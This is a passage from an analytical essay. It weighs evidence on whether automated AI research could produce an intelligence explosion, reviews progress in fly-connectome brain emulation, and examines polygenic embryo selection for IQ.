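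Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and researchers can replace each other. In the simplest version of their model, σ was 2.58, well above 1, which implies that a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

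In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As models grow, each such experiment takes more computing power, so the same chips can run fewer of them. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. More efficient algorithms would not relieve the shortage either, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and for the largest models in the same proportion.

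Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two answers. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also had no figures for how much compute most companies spent on research, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a bigger problem for the second version. The number of large experiments a company can run is research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption keeps that number constant, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. I would not put much weight on either estimate, but the difference between them shows that the answer depends on what kind of experiment AI research needs.

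Even with σ below 1, AI could speed research up a lot before a shortage of compute limited further gains. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses a common version of the formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. At that speed, ten years of progress would take four months. The limit is very sensitive to σ. If the formula gives thinking and compute equal weight, lowering σ to 0.5 reduces the maximum from about 30 times to twice.

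Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case where σ is exactly 1. A fixed supply of chips then never stops progress altogether, but adding researchers alone has only a third of the effect of increasing researchers and compute together. Dividing r by three puts all their central estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63. An r above 1 is therefore little evidence for an explosion on a fixed number of chips, unless there is also an argument that thinking can replace experiments unusually well.

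Small experiments might provide that argument. If researchers could learn what works in a large model from tests a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand times as many tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain only postpones the problem unless AI keeps getting better at extrapolating from small tests. Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's XLab, is pessimistic. He reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at scale need the most compute to find and confirm. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they invent.

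### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli asks what happens while AI is still taking over research tasks, and he separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute yields on those tasks.

An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient at the tasks it can do and to learn new ones. If AI became a million times more efficient at writing code but never learned to choose which project to pursue, choosing projects would soon take up nearly all the time, and progress would be limited by how fast humans could do it. If AI instead learned more and more tasks but became no more efficient, the same chips would be spread over more tasks, and the total amount of automated labour wouldn't grow. Each kind of progress therefore has its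 own r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the smaller one.

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. A ratio of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the factor of 2 needed to keep up the pace of progress.

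Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to humans. Only part of the growth in horizons comes from software, so he counts 46% of it. He estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

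Taken at face value, both returns exceed 1. But Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in only 49% of cases. The capability condition held in 85% and the efficiency condition in 56%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The comparison between the two conditions is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, and learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

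I think the capability estimate is the more fragile of the two. It assumes that a company could hand a task over to AI if AI completes it half the time in a test, and that length is the only thing that makes a task hard. A ten-minute decision about which project to drop may be harder to automate than a week of programming. The model also leaves out compute for experiments. If the pessimistic estimate by Whitfill and Wu is right, progress would stall even if both conditions held. On the other hand, the model would count an AI that chose research directions better than any human as only somewhat more efficient, and Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out a way an explosion might happen.

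### How much research AI does now

AI companies have published several measures of automation, and each counts something different. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. That share doesn't measure how much faster research went, and checking the code takes time too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

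Anthropic's newer measure addresses this question more directly. The company divided its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had each rated for how far AI had automated it. The share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. The rise is very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals, not the task list.

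The 26% also implies only a modest speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the same staff could get through about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). AI would have to do half of the work to double their output. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. AI does help with the other 74%, so the true gain is probably larger, but the index doesn't measure it.

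In *Research acceleration*, a post from 6 September 2026, OpenAI gave its own account of how AI speeds up its work and announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, that means a system that can complete well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also published a figure of 3.1 workdays of agent labour, which eWeek explains is the amount of work staff hand to AI agents, not the number of researchers the agents could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in.

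Use of these systems is growing. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding rose a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI probably would not devote so much scarce compute to these systems if it found them useless.

It is less clear whether the research itself has improved. In his 2026 article *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing flat performance on real research tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions from human scientists. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both results. By contrast, Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review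 at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. AI systems also do well when a program can score the result. They often beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they fail at complicated debugging.

Companies' estimates of their own speed-up are even weaker evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is not enough evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, since nearly all the existing evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

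### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI would have to help for the loop to sustain itself. They assume that r is 1, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency must lead to at least 1% more research effort. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points, so each additional point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

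To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic offered in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, and reaching 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

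Their conclusion depends on r. If r were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the loop would already have passed it. I doubt that it has. First, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Second, labour is only one input to research, so making employees four times as productive raises total research effort by less than fourfold.

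The overall pace of progress would be easier to interpret than surveys, and so far it shows no clear acceleration. Anthropic's system card from September 2026 reports no sustained doubling of that pace. The company had earlier estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than it was seeing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that estimate. Redwood guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, so a true fourfold gain would already be close. Since nobody has seen progress double, either the staff are less productive than they think or extra labour matters less than Redwood believes. If the first explanation is right, the loop could strengthen considerably as AI improves, but the second would make a strong loop less likely.

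### Why earlier feedback loops did not run away

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research normally has diminishing returns. He cites the finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. Naam makes a related point about the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers design new processors on computers that contain the company's earlier ones. Better processors run better simulations, which help the engineers improve the next processors. Intel's staff and machines together can do things that no single person could, yet the result was steady improvement over decades rather than an explosion.

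These are good examples of diminishing returns, but they don't show that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings. Over roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. That makes r about 5, or somewhat less for people alone, since Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort also includes equipment. Although ideas became much harder to find, each doubling of effort still produced several doublings of output. Progress in chips did not feed on itself and run away, because better chips did not do the engineers' jobs. Intel still had to hire people, and the supply of people grew slowly. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because each generation can replace humans in a larger share of the work that produces the next one. Intel's history is therefore a fair warning for as long as people remain essential to AI research,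 but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if they were not.

Thorstad also argues that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. Cunningham and colleagues build this into one of their models. Suppose training an AI system involves two procedures that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that procedure no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then stop until AI learned to improve the other procedure. A training run can also take three months or more, and a company cannot learn from the finished model until the run ends. Chan and colleagues suggest improving existing models repeatedly instead of starting again, and making training itself more efficient, but they say nobody knows how much this would help. I find bottlenecks a better reason for doubt than diminishing returns,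 because the estimates of r already include diminishing returns and mostly leave out bottlenecks.

The AI researcher François Chollet raises a more general objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that no single human brain can design an intelligence greater than itself. Civilisation might, because most human ability lies in accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains, but it has been improving itself for centuries without an intelligence explosion. He says the number of scientists has grown exponentially while science has advanced at a roughly steady pace.

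However, an AI company running millions of researchers with access to the world's literature would be closer to Chollet's civilisation than to a lone brain, and its population could double in months instead of decades. His observation about science is a more serious problem for the loop. Thorstad makes a similar one about computing, where exponential growth in hardware has often brought only steady gains in performance. The Capabilities Index has also risen steadily as compute has grown exponentially. A thousandfold gain in efficiency is worth about 45 points, or a little over three years of progress at the present rate of 14 points a year. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, that gain takes about a year and a half, so the index would rise about twice as fast as now on average. The second half of the gain would come in less than four months. If the relation between compute and the index holds,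 progress would look modest for the first year even if the loop works.

In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert doubts that such gains would add up to a transformation of whole fields. He expects AI to become reliable at many things it now rarely manages, while programmers' software remains subject to much the same constraints. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a version of this in which the loop accelerates only narrow skills. AI systems might become extremely good at making training cheaper, and at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but remain poor at judging which problems matter. They add that a narrow system optimising for some benchmark might still discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning while in use, and the gains could then spread quickly to everything else.

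## Could a copied human brain become superhuman?

Much of the doubt about automated AI research concerns abilities that AI may never acquire, such as judging which problems matter. A human brain copied into a computer would already have them. Copying would also avoid Vinge's objection that people might not know how to organise computing power into a superhuman mind, because the copy would use the brain's existing organisation. Its makers would need to know how the brain's parts behave and connect, but not how they produce thought together.

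Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for copying a human brain in 2008, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review the progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Both works distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The 2025 report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if you asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something plausible. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

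### What a copy could do that its original cannot

A perfect copy of a person would be no smarter than that person. But it would be software, so its owner could run it faster, duplicate it and change it.

Suppose a research project takes 1,000 person-years of work. Ten of those years must be done in sequence because each step depends on the one before, so extra people cannot shorten them. Any number of people can share the other 990. Suppose also that copies spend no time coordinating and never wait for an experiment.

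| Who does the work | Ten-year chain | Shared work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 years | 990 years | 1,000 years |
| One copy at 10x speed | 1 year | 99 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 10 years | 1 year | 11 years |
| 1,000 copies at 10x speed | 1 year | 0.1 years | 1.1 years |

Copying alone cannot bring the total below ten years, and speed alone leaves too much work for one mind, but together they finish the project in about 13 months. The assumption about experiments is very generous, since cells in a dish don't grow faster when the scientist thinks ten times as fast. A thousand copies of one scientist would also start with the same blind spots, unlike a thousand different scientists.

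Editing a copied brain could improve the mind itself. An experimenter could save a copy, change some connections in a duplicate, compare the two, and go back to the saved version if the change did harm. Repeating this many times and keeping the best results might eventually produce a mind better than any human's, even if nobody fully understood why the changes worked. Most changes would probably make the mind worse, though, since even drugs that act on a few kinds of receptor can disturb a person's mood or memory. If the copies were conscious, failed experiments might also harm them.

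### Recording, mapping and modelling

Making an emulation requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs. Recording has to come first because mapping destroys the brain.

Researchers record brain activity by making neurons glow when they are active and filming them through a microscope, or by inserting electrodes. Filming captures many neurons but usually misses individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. Electrodes detect spikes but typically reach only hundreds or a few thousand cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, measured by both the number of neurons and the recording speed, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Still, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain,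 half of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and roughly 1% of a mouse's brain.

To map a brain's structure, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses, or contacts, through which they signal to one another. According to *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), a Russian review in Troitsky Variant, the first connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, published in 2024, came from a female and contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

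In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the male equivalent in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). It also includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which the female brain map lacks. AI did much of the tracing, but the reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

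### What the fly's wiring can predict

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons from the female map. Each neuron has a voltage that starts at −52 millivolts. Signals from excitatory neurons raise it and signals from inhibitory neurons lower it, in proportion to the number of synapses, while the voltage leaks back towards its starting value. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets, and 1.8 milliseconds later its signal reaches the neurons it connects to.

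All the neurons obey the same equations with the same constants. They differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit others. Software predicts the second difference from the microscope images. The researchers tuned only one number, the strength assigned to every synapse. At the value they chose, the equations imply that about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

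This very simple model worked surprisingly well. When the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 responded in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to attraction to salt, would suppress feeding, and experiments on live flies confirmed this prediction.

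In a larger test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four caused some movement. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but always guessing "no movement" would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. Across all 164 predictions the researchers tested, the model was right 91% of the time. Without this test, it was right 84% of the time, which is a better guide to its ability.

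The model also made some informative mistakes. It wrongly predicted that activating a cell type called Phantom would not extend the proboscis. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which lets the neurons further along fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to lift. Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in live flies but not in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, a class of chemical messengers whose effects the connectome does not show, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

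Even a perfect score would have covered only antennal grooming and the start of feeding. The model does not simulate hunger, learning or memory, and an emulated scientist would need at least the last two.

### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself, and eats. The company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. It plans to emulate a mouse within two years and eventually a human, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, is now Eon's head of engineering.

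A few days later, Eon Systems explained in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) how the fly worked. The engineers had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model. Software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into movement. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds.

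| Behaviour | Contribution of the brain model | What engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | Controllers trained to imitate the leg movements of real flies |
| Turning | Activity in two types of steering neuron | A hand-chosen rule linking activity to turning |
| Grooming | A path from touch sensors to grooming neurons | Virtual dust and a controller for the movement |
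| Eating | A path from taste sensors to MN9 | A rule that turns MN9's activity into feeding |
| Seeing | Almost no effect on behaviour | A separate model of the visual system |

The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while the trained controllers generate the walking movements. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but an emulation of a fly would have to include the fly's equivalent of the engine. Eon also used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly.

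Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues showed that a realistic walk can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a virtual fly and trained a small additional network to translate between the two. The fly walked convincingly, but a worm has no legs, and its whole nervous system contains fewer neurons than a fly uses to control its leg muscles, so the skill must have come from the training.

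Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, thinks a random network connected to the virtual fly might also have made it walk. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that Eon had published too little for anyone to tell whether its fly was more accurate than one driven by a random network. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, makes a similar complaint in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. By October 2026 Eon had not published a peer-reviewed account of the work, according to Troitsky Variant.

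The release of the male fly connectome in September prompted many amateur demonstrations, including flies that played the video games Doom and Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies". *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the Beat Saber fly had overlearned one piece of music and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, the training was so flexible that the connectome hardly mattered. The new map includes the nerve cord, which should help engineers connect the brain to the body more realistically. But it still lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

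The sphinx doesn't prove that the brain in Eon's fly is useless. Shiu and colleagues had already tested the paths from taste to feeding and from touch to grooming without a trained body, so those parts have some experimental support. But we can learn almost nothing about the fly's brain from the lifelike walk that impressed most viewers.

### From flies to mice and humans

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

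Maximilian Schons, who wrote the article and led the 2025 report, now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He bases this on three recent inventions. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so cheaper light microscopes can resolve the connections. Protein barcodes make neurons light up in different colours, which helps software tell them apart. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct.

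Schons's figure is about $1.40 a neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects and $16,500 for the original worm map. Costs have fallen that far before, but nobody has yet mapped a whole brain at $1.40 a neuron. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the total.

The human brain has 86 billion neurons. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of neurons, it would be $120 billion for a human, based on Schons's figure for a mouse. If it rose in proportion to the amount of image data, it would be $200–280 billion, because Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human and about one exabyte, a thousandth of a zettabyte, for a mouse. Compression can reduce the data up to 128-fold, which would still leave at least 16 exabytes. So far, researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human brain at this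 resolution and have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Researchers at Fudan University in China have already run a model with 86 billion neurons, but it was not a copy of anyone's brain because they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. On 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used for AI, the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours.

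### Why data matters more than chips

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the shortage of data is a more fundamental limit than hardware. For example, scientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a simple model of them. Moore's law would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about a millionfold in those forty years, but the best worm models still reproduce only a few behaviours, and only for seconds at a time.

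Researchers lack the numbers needed to turn a wiring diagram into a working brain. A connectome gives the paths by which neurons can affect one another, but not how strongly they do so in a living animal (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*). Passive recordings often fit many different sets of connection strengths. Researchers can narrow these down by switching neurons on or off and watching what happens, preferably in the same animal they later map, but very few such datasets exist.

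An emulation that ran for longer than a few minutes would also need the right rules for how its synapses change as it learns. A single map of a dead brain records the synapses at only one moment, so it does not show how they change. Nobody knows how much molecular detail the rules require.

Recording every neuron in a mammal may remain impossible for a long time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. This would work for a human brain only if the rules found in a fly or a fish also hold in humans. Faster chips would not correct a model built on the wrong rules.

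Once someone has a good model of the brain, hardware becomes important again. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15–30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need about the same, a human brain would need 1.3–2.6 petabytes, which would fill 4,500–9,000 of the largest-memory GPUs they consider. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, one emulation would cost roughly $13,500–27,000 an hour. If that price halved every 1.7 years, the recent rate for AI computing, it would take 12 to 14 years to reach $100 an hour, and memory may not get cheaper that quickly. The thousand copies in the earlier example would fill at least 4.5 million GPUs, several times more than the largest known data centre holds.

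Speed also depends on chips. Just bringing the Fudan model up to natural speed would take about seven doublings in performance, or 14 years at the pace of Moore's law if the number of GPUs stayed the same. Restoring the missing synapses would take several more doublings. Better software could shorten the wait, for example by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, since most neurons are silent most of the time. Adding GPUs helps less than it does with many other programs, because the GPUs have to keep exchanging signals.

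Bostrom's example of a brain running 10,000 times faster also looks very ambitious because of the time needed to exchange signals. In the fly model, a signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to pass between neurons, so the computer would have 0.18 microseconds to deliver each one. Light travels only 54 metres in that time, and real networks are much slower. A tenfold speed-up would allow 180 microseconds, which is far more practical.

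Creating the first faithful emulation therefore depends mainly on biology and measurement, but making it superhuman depends on cheap, fast hardware. A single copy that thinks at human speed and costs $20,000 an hour to run would be a major scientific achievement, but it would not be superhuman, and it would cost far more than a human employee.

### Could emulation come before superhuman AI?

A copied human brain probably won't become superhuman before AI does. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that helped write the 2025 report, said in May 2026 that full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish could take three to eight years and that a human emulation was likely a few decades away. Schons also expects a human emulation to take decades. Eon's goal of emulating a mouse within two years looks unrealistic, because mapping a mouse brain would take about five years even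 on Schons's optimistic estimate. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and AI companies could miss their targets by ten years and still reach superhuman intelligence before brain emulation does.

Emulation could come first if AI stopped improving before it reached the human level, or if governments banned more powerful AI for a long time but allowed brain research to continue. A huge increase in funding would also help. But better AI is one of the main reasons brain mapping has become cheaper, so a halt in AI progress might also slow emulation.

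If superhuman AI came first, it might make emulation possible sooner by taking over the tracing, the modelling and the design of experiments. It would still have to wait for chemicals to penetrate tissue and for microscopes to scan it. It would also need to test the process on animals, because scanning would destroy the original brain, and a scan that missed something important could not be repeated. That could take months at least, during which the AI itself could keep improving. The emulation would probably also cost more to run than the AI.

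Some people would want emulations anyway, because they hope a mind copied from a human would keep human values. Schons first became interested in the subject because of this hope, though he writes that the pace of AI development has made him less certain of it. An inaccurate copy might also have a different personality from the original, and so different values.

Partial brain models could contribute to AI much sooner, because they only have to be useful. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) fixed the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and found the missing values by training the network to detect motion. The trained network correctly predicted how real neurons respond, including the cells that detect the direction of movement. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit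 Fly* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) trained a network wired like an entire fly brain to control a fly's body. As the sphinx showed, successful walking doesn't prove that the wiring helped. AI developers would have a reason to copy the wiring if a network that used it learned faster, or from fewer examples, than an ordinary network of the same size.

The Allen Institute expects that brain research might make AI more accurate, quicker to learn and more energy-efficient. The idea of artificial neural networks came from biology, but engineers developed the Transformer and most other recent advances with little help from neuroscience. Brain mapping is therefore more likely to affect superhuman AI through partial models of the brain than through a complete copy of a human brain, though developers may build superhuman AI without such models.

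## How far could genetics raise human intelligence?

Genetics was Good's fallback in case machine intelligence had a limit, and it is the biological route on Vinge's list. Unlike brain emulation, it doesn't require anyone to record, map or model a brain, because an embryo grows its own. Companies already sell the first step, choosing among a couple's embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Later steps could in theory raise intelligence far more, but they depend on biological techniques that nobody has yet made work in humans.

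### IQ and polygenic scores

An IQ test compares a person with other people of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, one in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 above 145. A score marks a position in a population, not an amount of brainpower, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as clever as someone with 100. Scores mean very little far above the range of the people who took the test.

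Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that scores embryos, put up subway posters claiming that "IQ is 50% genetic". Geneticists call this kind of figure heritability, and 50% means that genetic differences between people account for half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in IQ in some population. It doesn't mean that half of anyone's IQ comes from their genes, or that a laboratory can predict the genetic half of the variance from DNA.

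Researchers make genetic predictions with polygenic scores. They compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how strongly each common variant is associated with a higher or lower result. To score a new person or embryo, software multiplies each variant by its estimated effect and adds up the products. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, stresses that the score is little more than a weighted sum, despite companies' claims about AI. In one study he cites, which covered 813 traits, the average score explained only 1.6% of the variance. Scores for cognitive ability do better, explaining up to 11% among unrelated people, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*.

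A laptop can do that sum, so this route hardly depends on Moore's law. Reading DNA is also cheap. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whose *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016) is a long cost-benefit analysis, put the price of sequencing a whole genome at about $500, down from millions of dollars. It is harder to find people who have both given DNA and taken a good intelligence test.

### Why siblings are the real test

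A genetic score can predict IQ among strangers for reasons that don't help parents choose an embryo. Suppose a variant is common in a region with good schools. People who carry it will do better on tests, and the score will count it as raising IQ, even if it has no effect on the brain. But a couple's embryos would all have the same family and schools. They differ only in which half of each parent's DNA they inherited, so a company has to show that its score predicts differences in IQ between siblings.

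The evidence on this is mixed. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that about half of the prediction for cognitive and educational outcomes comes from differences between families. Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, found a much smaller drop when it tested its own score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The score explained 16.4% of the variance in test results in the population and the equivalent of about 12.6% between siblings. The results may differ because Herasight left data on years of schooling out of its score, since such data predict less well within families.

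Herasight has not disclosed exactly how it builds the score, so outsiders cannot check the accuracy figures. Herasight repeated the analysis with a weaker score based on public data and found a similar pattern. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry. In a sample of American children, its effect was about a third smaller among African Americans than among European Americans, and about two-fifths smaller among East Asian Americans.

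### Choosing the best of several embryos

If parents pick the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain over picking one at random is

expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(1 − ρ) × √R²

Here E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. ρ (rho) is the correlation between siblings' IQs, and R² is the share of the variance between siblings that the score explains.

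If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the variance among siblings is half the population's, which gives a standard deviation of 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. If the genetic score explains 19% of that variance, its predictions have a standard deviation of 10.6 × √0.19, or 4.6 points. Multiplying this by E(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, gives an expected gain of 5.4 points from choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos and 7.1 points from choosing among ten.

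| Embryos | Gain if the score explains 4% | Gain at 19% | Gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

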